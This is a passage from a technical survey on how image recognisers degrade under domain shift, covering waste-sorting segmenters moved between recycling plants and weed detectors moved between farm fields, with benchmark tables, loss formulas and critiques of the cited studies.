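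Evidence from crowded scenes is even scarcer. ReactBench includes 1,531 pictures with many objects of one kind, such as a flock of cranes. On average, the models gave the exact number in 23.8% of cases and the right range in 50.9%. But Zhou and colleagues left out pictures where overlap or blur made the count uncertain, and counting cranes doesn't test whether one kind of object makes a model report another. On a sorting belt, dozens of possible companions may surround each object, and none of these benchmarks measures how the companions' influence changes as a scene becomes more crowded.

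## Recycling belts: a model trained at one plant and used at another

On a recycling belt, the objects around an item give little information about what it is. A storm drain on a street makes a nearby fire hydrant more likely, but a crushed can on a belt may lie beside almost anything. A recogniser therefore must rely mainly on each item's appearance, which can change from one plant to the next. In 2022, researchers measured the effect of such a change using images from a plant in Massachusetts and another in Vermont.

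### Sorting by material

The Massachusetts plant receives mixed recyclables and separates them into paper, plastic, metal and other materials. Bashkirova, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroWaste Dataset*, filmed a line that carries mostly paper, from which workers remove everything else. The dataset covers four kinds of material that they take off the belt:

- cardboard, including cereal boxes and food cartons
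- soft plastic, such as bags and wrapping
- rigid plastic, such as bottles and food containers
- metal, such as cans

Paper and the belt itself count as background, which gives a segmenter five classes to choose from.

The items arrive crushed, torn and dirty, and many are translucent or partly covered. A flattened bottle is hard to recognise by its shape, and colour does not always help. Cardboard and brown paper can look almost the same and differ only in thickness and stiffness. Trained annotators marked cardboard pixels with a precision of 79.6% and a recall of 72.0%, or an IoU of about 0.61. When one item covered the middle of another, the annotators outlined the visible parts as separate objects because they could not be sure the parts belonged together.

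### Why labelled images are scarce

Filming can disrupt a working plant, so Bashkirova, Abdelfattah and colleagues used two small battery-powered stands. The stands had cameras about a metre above the belt, lamps to keep the light steady and pads to absorb vibration. The team recorded 95 minutes of video during about two hours of operation, then used software to correct lens distortion and motion blur.

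The labelled set contains 4,503 frames. Outlining the items in each frame and reviewing the outlines took about 12.5 minutes, or roughly 940 hours for the whole set. The researchers did not use a crowdsourcing site because the work required training.

The researchers also tried labels that take less work to make. One camera filmed the start of the line and another filmed the end, after workers had removed the unwanted items, so each frame needed only the label "before" or "after". The best segmenter trained on these labels reached an mIoU of 34.1%, compared with 52.1% for one trained on outlines. A network trained this way could also learn differences between the two camera positions, because those differences predict the label as well as the unwanted items do.

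Companies that build sorting systems keep their images private. *Robust and Label-Efficient Deep Waste Detection* (2025) reports that academic research lags well behind commercial work, and that most academic studies use outdated detectors and simple images from controlled settings. Published scores may therefore understate what the best commercial systems can do.

Even a large dataset from one plant may not suit another, because waste varies with place, season and machinery. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *SortWaste*, describe a Portuguese plant where magnets remove most of the metal before the waste reaches the camera, and where moisture makes cardboard fall apart. A plant without magnets would have more metal at the same point on the line, which is a label shift.

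Labelling rules also differ. A milk carton is "cardboard" in ZeroWaste but belongs to a separate class in SortWaste, so moving a model between the two datasets without changing the labels would also involve concept shift.

### Errors at a single plant

Segmenters make many errors on ZeroWaste even when the training and test frames come from the same plant. The table gives the IoU for each class. Bashkirova, Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the DeepLabv3+ network, and COSNet dates from 2025. Javaid, Noman and colleagues introduced EWSegNet in *Towards Effective Waste Segmentation for Automated Waste Recycling in Cluttered Background* (2026).

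| Class | DeepLabv3+ | COSNet | EWSegNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 91.0% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Cardboard | 54.5% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Soft plastic | 63.2% | 65.9% | 63.2% |
| Rigid plastic | 24.8% | 37.2% | 33.3% |
| Metal | 27.1% | 29.6% | 35.1% |
| Mean | 52.1% | 56.7% | 56.4% |

EWSegNet uses both filters that compare nearby pixels and a Fourier transform, which relates distant parts of the image. Another component, which sharpens object boundaries and emphasises the regions inside them, added 2.3 points. A different training speed raised the mean to 57.1%, so scores on this test have risen by about five points in five years.

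Some of the remaining errors come from materials that look alike. Javaid and colleagues show examples where all three networks they compared labelled paper as cardboard. The IoU for cardboard is now close to the 0.61 that trained annotators reached before expert review. As with the cans and cartons of Plant B, more pictures of the same kind may not help much if the camera does not capture the difference in thickness between paper and cardboard.

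For metal and rigid plastic, scarcity of examples is probably a larger problem. The dataset contains 18,535 pieces of cardboard and only 386 pieces of metal. DeepLabv3+ could fit the training frames, scoring 76.2% on metal and 65.5% on rigid plastic, but it did far worse on new examples. It scored 3.4% on metal in the validation frames and 27.1% in the test frames, although both came from the same plant. Each of these two sets contained only about 60 metal objects, so a difference of several points between two networks may be due to chance.

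Bashkirova, Abdelfattah and colleagues added examples by pasting metal and rigid plastic from photographs of litter into the frames. Training on these pictures raised DeepLabv3+'s mIoU on the original test frames by only 0.4 points, improving the results for metal but worsening those for rigid plastic.

EWSegNet scored 74.1% on the version of the dataset with pasted objects. But pasted objects also appear in that version's test frames, where they make up 94% of the metal and 74% of the rigid plastic. A network could recognise pasted objects partly by traces of the pasting, so the score is a poor guide to performance on a real belt.

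In *An Ensemble Learning Approach towards Waste Segmentation in Cluttered Environment*, Jafar, Saadat and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of two networks and reported a still higher figure, an IoU of 0.83 on ZeroWaste. They appear to have pooled the pixels of all classes instead of averaging over classes, which gives the background much more weight. The 2021 network, DeepLabv3+, labelled 91.4% of test pixels correctly. If each wrong pixel counts as one false positive and one false negative, its pooled IoU is 0.914/(0.914 + 2 × 0.086), or 0.84, so it would do about as well as the ensemble on that measure.

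### From Massachusetts to Vermont

The VisDA 2022 challenge, part of an annual competition in domain adaptation, tested how well segmenters perform when moved to another plant. It ran from June to October 2022, and *VisDA 2022 Challenge* (Bashkirova, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes the data and results. Teams received the labelled Massachusetts frames and 6,466 unlabelled frames from a plant in Vermont. The organisers labelled another 250 Vermont frames for validation and 1,004 for the final test. They had filmed both plants by the same procedure, but one in autumn and the other in spring.

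Before the competition, the organisers trained two segmenters on Massachusetts frames alone. DeepLabv2 is an older convolutional network, and SegFormer is a transformer.

| Segmenter | mIoU in Massachusetts | mIoU in Vermont | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 47.8% | 30.5% | 17.3 points |
| SegFormer | 56.0% | 45.5% | 10.5 points |

DeepLabv2 lost over a third of its score and SegFormer just under a fifth. The organisers concluded that SegFormer's features were more robust to the shift. The comparison does not show that transformers are more robust in general, because the two networks also differ in other ways, and the winning team later did much better in Vermont with a convolutional network.

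### What changed between the plants

Location, season and the mix of materials changed together, and the machinery and lighting may have changed too. The challenge therefore shows a domain shift but not its cause. It does not prove that the segmenters had relied on a colour or size that stopped matching the material. Waterbirds supports such a conclusion because it varies the background separately from the bird. A comparable test here would recolour or resize items in the same frames, or film one plant in both seasons.

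A change in the mix of materials can lower IoU even if every item looks the same as before. Suppose a segmenter finds 700 of 1,000 metal pixels and wrongly marks 300 background pixels as metal. The IoU is 700/1,300, or 0.54. At a plant with half as much metal, the same segmenter would find 350 of 500 metal pixels. If it still marked 300 background pixels wrongly, the IoU would fall to 350/800, or 0.44.

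The two test sets may also differ in difficulty. The published results include no segmenter trained on labelled Vermont frames, so the 45.5% can't be compared with a local score. The winning entry eventually reached 59.7% in Vermont without using labels from there, which is higher than EWSegNet's best score of 57.1% on its own plant in 2026. Although the networks are different, this is a reason not to treat the Massachusetts score as the upper limit for a segmenter in Vermont. The move itself could have lowered scores by more or less than the differences in the table.

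### Self-training with pseudo-labels

All three winning teams used self-training, in which a model labels new images and then learns from its own labels. These are called pseudo-labels because nobody has checked them. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *1st Place Solution to NeurIPS 2022 Challenge on Visual Domain Adaptation*, describe the winning procedure:

1. They trained an initial model on the labelled Massachusetts frames and the unlabelled Vermont frames, using an existing method called DAFormer.
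2. This model predicted a class for every pixel of the unlabelled Vermont frames.
3. They ignored all pixels for which the model's confidence was below 0.9.
4. They made three copies of the model and trained each further on the remaining pseudo-labels. One copy saw frames with altered brightness and colour, another saw frames with random noise, and the third saw frames cut into tiles and shuffled.
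5. They averaged the parameters of the initial model and the three copies to produce one final model. This technique is called a model soup, and the result takes no longer to run than a single model.

In its usual form, the loss for step 4 is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i m_i log q_i(ŷ_i)

where N is the number of pixels, ŷ_i is the pseudo-label of pixel i, and q_i(ŷ_i) is the probability that the copy now gives to that class. The mask m_i is 1 if the initial model's confidence was at least 0.9, and 0 otherwise.

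Suppose the initial model gives a pixel a 95% probability of being cardboard. The pixel keeps that label. If a copy gives cardboard only 70% after noise has been added, its loss on this pixel is −log 0.7, or 0.36, and training raises the probability, so the copy learns to recognise Vermont cardboard under more varied conditions. A pixel with 60% for soft plastic and 35% for rigid plastic does not affect the training.

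The threshold removes low-confidence labels but not high-confidence mistakes. If the initial model labels a piece of brown paper as cardboard with 93% confidence, the wrong label stays in the training set and further training reinforces it. Self-training therefore depends on most of the initial model's high-confidence pixel labels being correct.

DAFormer uses pseudo-labels too, but updates them throughout training. One version of the network, the teacher, labels the target frames, and another, the student, learns from those labels. The third-placed team's method, PICO++, also gave these labels less weight when the teacher was confident about fewer pixels.

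### Where the winning score came from

Kim, Seo and colleagues measured the score on the Vermont test frames after each stage.

| Stage | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Training on Massachusetts frames only | 56.5% |
| Adaptation with DAFormer | 58.7% |
| Further self-training, each of the three copies | 58.9% to 59.0% |
| Averaged model | 59.4% |

The organisers give slightly different figures for the first and last stages, 56.4% and 59.7%. On either set of figures, the unlabelled Vermont frames added about three points, and most of the gain came from DAFormer rather than the extra round of self-training.

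The choice of network made a much larger difference. Kim, Seo and colleagues replaced DAFormer's usual backbone, the same transformer as in SegFormer, with ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which is much larger than the 1,000-class ImageNet. Trained without any Vermont images, this network scored about 11 points higher than SegFormer.

The organisers separated the effects of the network and its pretraining by running DAFormer with three backbones. The original transformer scored 52.3%. ConvNeXt-L with ordinary ImageNet pretraining scored 56.4%, and the larger pretraining set raised this to 58.7%.

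Adaptation generally helped more when the starting model was weaker. The second-placed team's model rose from 38.3% to 55.5% with Vermont images, the third-placed team's from 47.2% to 54.4%, and the fourth-placed team's only from 50.5% to 51.7%. Only the top three of the eight teams in the final phase beat the organisers' DAFormer baseline.

Adding unlabelled images can also lower a method's score. In the earlier tests at the Massachusetts plant, the score of a method called ReCo fell from 52.3% to 44.1%, while that of another, CCT, rose from 29.3% to 32.5%. Bashkirova, Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that ReCo's score fell because the method depends on context, and a belt provides very little context.

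A similar difference between belts and streets may explain why DAFormer did worse when it selected images with rare classes more often during training, as it normally does. The second-placed team scored 47.1% on the validation frames with this feature and 56.6% without it. Kim, Seo and colleagues also found it harmful, and they suggest that rare and common classes tend to appear together in street scenes, as bicycles and people do, but not on a recycling belt.

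### Synthetic images lowered the scores

The organisers had expected computer-generated images to make up for the shortage of real ones. Their SynthWaste dataset contains 20,990 images made by dropping random objects onto a virtual belt in a game engine. The program varied the lighting, camera position, clutter and mix of materials, and labelled every pixel automatically. A second version replaced the objects' textures with ones taken from photographs of the same type of material.

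Adding synthetic pictures lowered SegFormer's mIoU in Vermont from 45.5% to 42.6% and DAFormer's from 52.3% to 48.3%. None of the three winning teams used synthetic pictures. The second-place team compared several mixtures on the validation frames.

| Labelled training images | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 20.4% |
| All synthetic and all real | 45.5% |
| Equal numbers of synthetic and real | 51.1% |
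| Real only | 56.6% |

The synthetic pictures far outnumbered the real ones, and using equal numbers of each reduced the damage but did not remove it. The organisers attribute the poor results to generated images looking different from real ones, a difference that variety alone was evidently not enough to overcome. The experiments cover one synthetic dataset and simple ways of mixing it with real frames, so more realistic pictures or better training methods could still help.

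### Results for each material in Vermont

The next table divides the final scores by class. All four methods used labelled Massachusetts frames and unlabelled Vermont frames.

| Class | DAFormer | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 90.8% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| Cardboard | 59.7% | 65.9% | 63.9% | 61.7% |
| Soft plastic | 48.6% | 54.8% | 51.2% | 43.3% |
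| Rigid plastic | 38.4% | 48.4% | 41.8% | 44.4% |
| Metal | 23.8% | 36.5% | 28.3% | 31.2% |
| Mean | 52.3% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 54.4% |

Counting the background raises every mean score. Without it, the winner averaged 51.4% on the four materials a robot would have to remove, and DAFormer averaged 42.6%. The winner beat DAFormer by 12.6 points on metal and 10.0 on rigid plastic, roughly twice its gains on cardboard and soft plastic.

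The third-placed method scored higher on average than the baseline, DAFormer, but 5.3 points lower on soft plastic, although the organisers describe its improvement as consistent across all four materials. A plant that mainly needed to remove plastic bags would have been better off with DAFormer.

The winner in Vermont scored 15 points higher on rigid plastic than EWSegNet did in Massachusetts, and 8 points lower on soft plastic. The scores come from different networks, but the pattern suggests that each plant may have its own difficult materials, so engineers can't use an overall score from one plant to predict which materials will cause trouble at another.

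### Measuring clutter

With newer data, researchers can examine clutter separately from the change of plant. SortWaste, published in January 2026, contains 5,261 frames from 18 minutes of video at the Portuguese plant, which handles unsorted household waste. Annotators drew about 87,500 boxes in eight classes. Frames average nearly 17 labelled objects, compared with about six in ZeroWaste, where annotators did not outline paper.

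Inácio and colleagues propose a measure of how cluttered a frame is:

ClutterScore = 0.20 H_c + 0.32 N + 0.15 H_s + 0.33 O

Each component runs from 0 to 1. H_c is the entropy of the classes, which is high when a frame contains an even mixture of materials. N is the number of objects, scaled so that the emptiest frame in the dataset scores 0 and the fullest scores 1. H_s is the entropy of object sizes, and O measures how much the boxes overlap. In the most cluttered group of frames, with scores from 0.6 to 0.8, H_c averaged 0.80, N averaged 0.91, H_s averaged 0.93 and O averaged 0.14. They contribute 0.16, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.05 to the score, for a total of 0.64.

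Detection became steadily less accurate as the score rose above 0.4. In the most cluttered group, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 0.60. All four detectors did worse on cluttered frames than on the full test set. Some frames with low scores were also difficult, perhaps because the score does not measure dirt, damage or deformation.

The formula is weaker evidence that clutter causes the errors. Inácio and colleagues chose the weights according to how strongly each component correlated with detection accuracy, so the score is partly built to correlate with accuracy. Scaling N to the range of object counts in each dataset also makes it hard to compare plants. A frame with 20 objects gets an N of 0.5 if frames in its dataset contain 0 to 40 objects, but 0.8 if they contain 0 to 25. Engineers would need to use the same limits for both plants.

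The results again differ widely by class. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the detectors' average precision was 0.84 to 0.88 for PET, the plastic used in most drinks bottles, but only 0.04 to 0.12 for cardboard. Inácio and colleagues suggest that cardboard did badly because it was rare, but PET bottles for cooking oil were even rarer in the training frames and scored 0.65 to 0.80, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Cardboard that is wet and falling apart may have no consistent appearance.

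Training and test frames came from the same 18 minutes of video, divided into 40-second scenes. The scores therefore do not measure how the detectors would perform at another plant or in another season, as Inácio and colleagues acknowledge.

### More plants and rare items

*WasteBench* (2026) compares six public datasets from conveyor belts, litter photographs, aerial images and inland water. On average, detectors trained on one dataset kept only 18% to 48% of their mAP on the others. Moving between conveyor datasets from different plants was only slightly easier than moving between different kinds of scene. These losses are larger than those in VisDA, where the organisers filmed both plants in the same way and used the same labels. Training on 100 labelled images from the new setting recovered 77% to 93% of the accuracy of a detector trained there, so *WasteBench* recommends planning to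 label a small set of local images with every move.

A hundred local images may still contain very few examples of a rare item. Food and drink cartons seldom make up more than 1% of the weight of material arriving at US recycling plants, according to the Carton Council, an industry group. In October 2026, Quinn reported in *Cartons are ready for their close-up in MRF image library project* that the group had opened a free library of carton photographs for training sorting systems. The photographs show cartons torn, dirty and squashed, as they usually reach a plant. Glacier, which makes sorting robots, uses the library, and the Carton Council is asking for more photographs.

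The library addresses the shortage of examples and the difference between intact and flattened cartons, but it could also introduce a new spurious cue. If most of a plant's carton pictures came from the library and most pictures of other items came from its own camera, the belt or lighting in the library pictures would predict the label "carton", much as the watermark did in ImageNet. Engineers could check for this by testing the system on cartons filmed by the plant's own camera, and could reduce the problem by adding library-style pictures of other waste to the training set.

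## Farm fields: crops and weeds of the same colour

A weeding robot faces the same problem as Plant B, where cans and cartons came in the same colours. The robot can use colour to find plants, because leaves are green and most soil is brown, but a young crop plant and the weed beside it may be the same green. Networks tend to rely on colour when it predicts the label, but here it predicts only whether something is a plant. Size is an unreliable substitute, since crops and weeds pass through the same sizes as they grow, and a higher camera makes both look smaller. The robot leaves any weed it misses to compete with the crop, and it sprays or pulls out any crop plant it mistakes for a weed.

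### Separating plants from soil

Early systems needed no training. They calculated a vegetation index for each pixel, a number that is high for leaves and low for soil, and compared it with a threshold. For ordinary colour cameras, the best-known index is excess green. *A Public Image Database for Benchmark of Plant Seedling Classification Algorithms* (2017) traces it to a 1995 comparison of colour formulas by Woebbecke and colleagues. If r, g and b are the shares of red, green and blue in a pixel's total brightness, the index is

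ExG = 2g − r − b

The three shares add up to 1, so the index equals 3g − 1 and depends only on the green share, g. A leaf pixel with red, green and blue values of 80, 120 and 50 has a green share of 0.48 and an index of 0.44. A soil pixel with values of 120, 100 and 80 has a green share of one third and an index of 0. In *Towards reducing chemical usage for weed control in agriculture*, the researchers tried several thresholds by hand on a young maize field and chose 0.08, which corresponds to a green share of 0.36.

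Leaves also reflect near-infrared light strongly. With a camera that records it, a program can use the normalised difference vegetation index, which *Geometrical Stem Detection from Image Data for Precision Agriculture* (2018) gives as

NDVI = (NIR − R)/(NIR + R)

where NIR and R are the near-infrared and red values.

The right threshold changes with soil, light and growth stage. Otsu's method, a common way to choose it automatically, picks the value that best divides the pixels into two groups. Milioto, Lottes and Stachniss (2017) show in *Real-time Semantic Segmentation of Crop and Weed for Precision Agriculture Robots* that it failed on seedlings, which filled too little of the image to form a clear group. Thresholds that adapted to each part of the image could find the seedlings, but the same settings broke large plants into pieces. Late in the season the soil is the smaller group, and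 *Multi-feature machine learning model for automatic segmentation of green fractional vegetation cover* reports that excess green with an automatic threshold performed poorly once leaves hid most of the ground.

Colour can be enough to detect weeds where no crop is growing. Australian farmers leave fields fallow to save soil moisture, and any living plant there counts as a weed. Coleman, Salter and Walsh (2022), in *OpenWeedLocator (OWL)*, built a detector from a small computer and a camera for about 400 Australian dollars and tested four colour formulas in seven fallow fields. On average, 79% of the detections were correct, but the device found only 52% of the weeds. It often missed purplish sowthistle and thin-leaved grasses. In one field, sunlight reflecting off pale canola stubble caused so many false detections that, on average, only 27% of detections were correct.

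A threshold on excess green cannot separate crop from weeds when their leaves have the same share of green. Jeon, Tian and Zhu (2011), in *Robust Crop and Weed Segmentation under Uncontrolled Outdoor Illumination*, therefore used the index only to find plants and then gave a small neural network measurements of each plant's shape. The image processing had an error rate of 2.1% to 2.9%, but the network recognised only 72.6% of the crop plants and classed the rest as weeds, so a robot that sprayed every plant classed as a weed would have sprayed more than a quarter of the crop.

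Milioto and colleagues trained a segmenter on sugar beet fields near Bonn and tested it near Bonn, Zurich and Stuttgart. Its input was the colour image plus 11 channels calculated from that image, including excess green. The table gives the IoU for each class.

| Class | Bonn | Zurich | Stuttgart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Weeds | 59.2% | 23.4% | 26.4% |
| Crop | 83.7% | 22.4% | 57.7% |

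The network still recognised soil almost perfectly in the new fields, so nearly all of the drop in performance came from confusing crops with weeds and misplacing the outlines of plants. Part of the drop for crops near Zurich came from their scarcity, as with metal on a recycling belt. Crops covered 0.4% of the pixels there, compared with 1.7% near Bonn. The network still found 88.7% of the crop pixels near Zurich, but only 23.1% of the pixels it labelled as crop were correct.

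### Growth stage and camera height

A weed covers more pixels as it grows and as the camera gets closer. For *WeedsGalore*, Celikkan, Kunzmann and colleagues (2025) flew a drone 5 metres above a maize field, and each pixel covered 2.5 millimetres of ground. A seedling 5 centimetres across would span 20 pixels. For *BAWSeg*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) photographed barley from 120 metres, with 6.35 centimetres of ground per pixel, so the same seedling would be smaller than one pixel.

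Weeds can become harder to find even as they grow. *Quantifying Efficacy and Limits of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Technology* describes drone flights over a sunflower field on three dates. By the last date, 57 days after sowing, the weeds were larger, but the sunflowers' shadows hid many of them. In pictures taken from 40 metres with a multispectral camera, which also records bands outside visible light, detection accuracy was 11% lower than on the first date and 31% lower than on the second.

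### Between cotton and soybean

Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, measured how well a weed detector works in a field it was not trained on. Their study, published in August 2026, uses four datasets:

- soybean: 637 drone photographs from a field in Mississippi, taken from 25 feet (7.6 metres) and cut into 1,628 tiles
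- cotton: 590 new drone photographs from the same region, taken from the same height and cut into 5,706 tiles
- CoFly-WeedDB: 207 drone pictures of a cotton field in Greece
- CottonWeedDet12: 5,648 pictures of weeds in cotton, taken at ground level

Every detector was a Faster R-CNN with the same ResNet-50 backbone, pretrained on COCO, and had to find a single class, "weed". The researchers converted all images to a common input size, but the sizes of the boxes around the weeds still spanned nearly three orders of magnitude. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with one column per target.

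| Trained on | Soybean | Cotton | CottonWeedDet12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 76.8 | 37.4 | 94.5 |
| Soybean | – | 7.5 | 18.8 |
| Cotton | 57.8 | – | 31.8 |
| CoFly-WeedDB | 4.1 | 1.3 | 14.3 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | 6.0 | 1.5 | – |

Five of the nine transfers scored in single digits. A detector's score on its own dataset did not reliably predict its performance on others. For example, the CottonWeedDet12 detector fell from 94.5 on its own data to 6.0 on soybean and 1.5 on cotton.

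Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two datasets share weed species or scale, and that scores drop to near zero when both differ. This fits the result from cotton to soybean, because the drone photographed both crops from the same height in the same region. It does not explain why the reverse transfer failed, because any overlap in species or scale is the same in both directions. The cotton detector reached 75% of the local score on soybean, but the soybean detector reached only 20% of the local score on cotton.

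The cotton pictures may be harder than the others. A detector trained on cotton scored only 37.4 on them, and detectors trained on other sources scored no higher than 7.5. Cotton was also the best source for both of the other targets, perhaps because a detector trained on difficult pictures can cope with easier ones, though the reverse may not be true. But the cotton set has more than three times as many tiles as the soybean set, which could also have made it a better source. Training on a cotton set cut to the size of the soybean set would help separate the two explanations.

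### Feature alignment and self-distillation

Prabhakar and colleagues then tried two methods of adapting a detector with unlabelled pictures from the target field. Both also continue to train on the labelled source pictures.

Adversarial feature alignment adds a domain classifier, a small network that receives the detector's internal features and predicts which field they came from. The domain classifier trains to reduce its own loss, L_domain. The part of the detector that computes the features trains to reduce

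L_detection − λ L_domain

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Because of the minus sign, features that confuse the domain classifier lower the total. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the domain classifier's training signal before it reaches the features. Prabhakar and colleagues used one domain classifier for whole images and another for individual candidate objects.

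If the features from both fields look alike, what the detector learned about weeds in one field should apply in the other. However, the domain classifier has no labels from the target field, so training may match soybean plants to the weeds in the cotton pictures, especially when crop and weed look similar.

Self-distillation uses two copies of the detector as student and teacher, like DAFormer on the recycling belts. The teacher's parameters follow the student's as a moving average:

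θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student

With α = 0.999, for example, each step moves the teacher a thousandth of the way towards the student, which smooths out short-term fluctuations. The teacher processes target images, and the student learns to reproduce its predictions from the same images with parts masked out. The predictions are probabilities, so they preserve more of the teacher's uncertainty than fixed pseudo-labels do, but the student can still learn the teacher's errors.

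Both methods worsened the most successful transfer, cotton to soybean. Averaged over five runs each, the score fell from 57.8 to 42.8 with alignment and to 50.3 with self-distillation. On the other pairs, alignment never gained more than one point, and one training run broke down. Self-distillation did better, raising the score on seven of the nine pairs. With CottonWeedDet12 as the target, it raised the score from 18.8 to 36.9 when the source was soybean, but lowered it from 14.3 to 6.3 when the source was CoFly-WeedDB.

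The researchers used the default settings of a published software package, and more tuning might have improved the adapted detectors. But their selection method favoured adaptation, because they used labelled target images to choose the best checkpoint from each adaptation run and only source images to choose the unadapted detector.

A different kind of alignment helped classifiers recognise broad-leaved dock, a green weed, among green meadow grass. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images*, Schrag, Turkoglu and colleagues (2026) trained the classifiers on pictures taken by a robot on Danish farms and tested them on drone pictures of Swiss meadows. They penalised differences in average and spread between the features of the two sets of pictures, instead of using a domain classifier. They scored the results by F1, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and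 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

After ordinary training, ResNets had a median F1 of 0.15 to 0.2 across the flights. Alignment raised the median to 0.36, and to 0.45 when the researchers treated the five Danish places and dates as separate sources. Both cameras recorded about 1 millimetre of ground per pixel, so dock plants of the same age were about the same size in both sets. This may be one reason alignment worked better here than between cotton and soybean.

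A better starting network helped far more. DINOv3, the large network trained on unlabelled images, reached a median of 0.81 after further training on the Danish pictures alone, but results varied widely between flights. On one flight, this model found every tile that contained dock, but only 4% of the tiles it marked were correct. Large-leaved dandelions, which were rare in the Danish pictures, caused many of the false detections. On another flight, most of the models labelled at least part of a car as dock, probably because the Danish pictures contained no cars.

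### Twenty-five labelled pictures

In few-shot fine-tuning, the alternative to unlabelled adaptation, engineers train an existing detector a little further on a handful of labelled pictures from the new field. Prabhakar and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 25 labelled tiles and repeated each test with different random selections.

| Source and target | No labels | 5 tiles | 10 tiles | 25 tiles | All tiles |
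|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton to soybean | 57.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| CottonWeedDet12 to soybean | 6.0 | 40.9 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 84.9 |
| CoFly-WeedDB to soybean | 4.1 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 62.9 | 75.4 |
| Soybean to cotton | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 35.1 |
| CottonWeedDet12 to cotton | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 43.2 |
| CoFly-WeedDB to cotton | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 41.3 |

With 25 labelled soybean tiles, the cotton detector did about as well on soybean as a detector trained on the whole soybean set, which scored 76.8. The cotton detector was 3.2 points ahead, but the selection of tiles typically changes the score by at least that much. On cotton, training with 25 tiles made almost no difference, whichever source dataset was used. The choice of source mattered most when labels were scarce. With five soybean tiles, the cotton detector led the CottonWeedDet12 detector by 26 points, but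 with all the tiles the two scored the same.

Trying 25 tiles on a new farm takes little labelling, since one of the original drone photographs yields about 48 tiles and 25 cover roughly half of it. The full procedure takes more, because Prabhakar and colleagues again used a separate set of labelled target pictures to decide when to stop training. A farm with only 25 labelled tiles could not do this, and it would also need labelled pictures to find out whether the detector works.

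The sensible order is therefore to label a test set from the new field, measure the existing detector on it, and then add training labels in small batches. A day of labelling may be enough if the score climbs, as it did on soybean. If the score stays flat, as it did on cotton, the farm needs either a much larger labelled set or different pictures, for example from a lower flight. Even with all the labels, no detector scored above 43.2 on cotton. Only two drone targets have been tested, so nobody can yet predict whether a new field will behave like soybean or cotton. Unlabelled adaptation is worth trying only when there is a test set to show whether it does harm.

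Milioto and colleagues used slightly more labels, retraining only the last layer of their Bonn network on 100 pictures from each new place. They used 20 of the 100 to decide when to stop training. Average accuracy for whole plants rose from 72% to 90% near Zurich and from 77% to 92% near Stuttgart.

### Seven datasets, one class

A newer detector, tested on more datasets, also transferred poorly. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (September 2026) trained YOLO26s on each of seven public datasets and tested each trained model on all seven. "Weed" was the only class, but the crops stayed in the pictures, so a box around a crop plant counted as a false positive. The average mAP, on the stricter COCO version of the measure, was 0.603 on the dataset used for training and 0.148 on the others.

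The first figure may overstate performance, because for five of the datasets the researchers split the pictures into training and test sets at random, which can put pictures of the same plants in both. But the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

Transfer seems to work better when the training and test datasets share species. The best scores, 0.562 and 0.551, came from detectors trained on two different datasets and tested on pictures of Palmer amaranth, a kind of pigweed that both training sets included. As with cotton and soybean, transfer was often better in one direction than in the other.

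Zdraveska and colleagues also trained one detector on all seven training sets together. It averaged 0.623 across the seven test sets, slightly more than the separate detectors averaged on their own test sets, but scored only 0.324 on pictures from a robot in maize and bean fields. The result is useful for a company that serves several known farms, but it does not show how the combined detector would do on a new farm, because every test set had a matching training set. Leaving one dataset out of training at a time would test that.

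### Crop rows, extra bands and heat

Because farmers sow crops in rows, position can sometimes separate crop from weed when colour can't. Milioto and colleagues describe a system by Wendel and Underwood that labelled everything in a row as crop and everything else as weed, to produce training labels without human work. This method mislabels weeds that grow in the row, and a network trained on its labels could learn position as a spurious cue.

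A multispectral camera may detect differences that people can't see. Celikkan and colleagues recorded near-infrared and red edge, a narrow band between red and near-infrared, as well as the three visible colours. They labelled 156 pictures of maize and its weeds and trained the same segmenter with three bands and with five. The table gives IoU.

| Task and class | Visible colour | Five bands |
|---|---|---|
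| Crop, weed and background: mean | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Maize | 67.9% | 72.9% |
| All weeds | 72.1% | 77.3% |
| Separate weed types: mean | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Amaranth | 74.3% | 76.2% |
| Quickweed | 6.3% | 21.1% |

The two extra bands helped but did not remove the confusion. With all five bands, the segmenter still labelled 13% of maize pixels as weeds and 28% of quickweed pixels as amaranth, another similar-looking broad-leaved plant. The large gain for quickweed was measured on only 31 plants in the test pictures. With a second type of segmenter, the extra bands lowered the score for maize from 70.2% to 69.5%.

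Galymzhankyzy and Martinson (2025), in *Lightweight Multispectral Crop-Weed Segmentation for Precision Agriculture*, report a much larger benefit on the same dataset. Their five-band network had an mIoU of 78.9%, 15.8 points above models that used only visible colour. The colour models therefore scored about 63%, well below the 79.3% that Celikkan and colleagues obtained from colour for three classes, so much of the gain may be due to a weak baseline.

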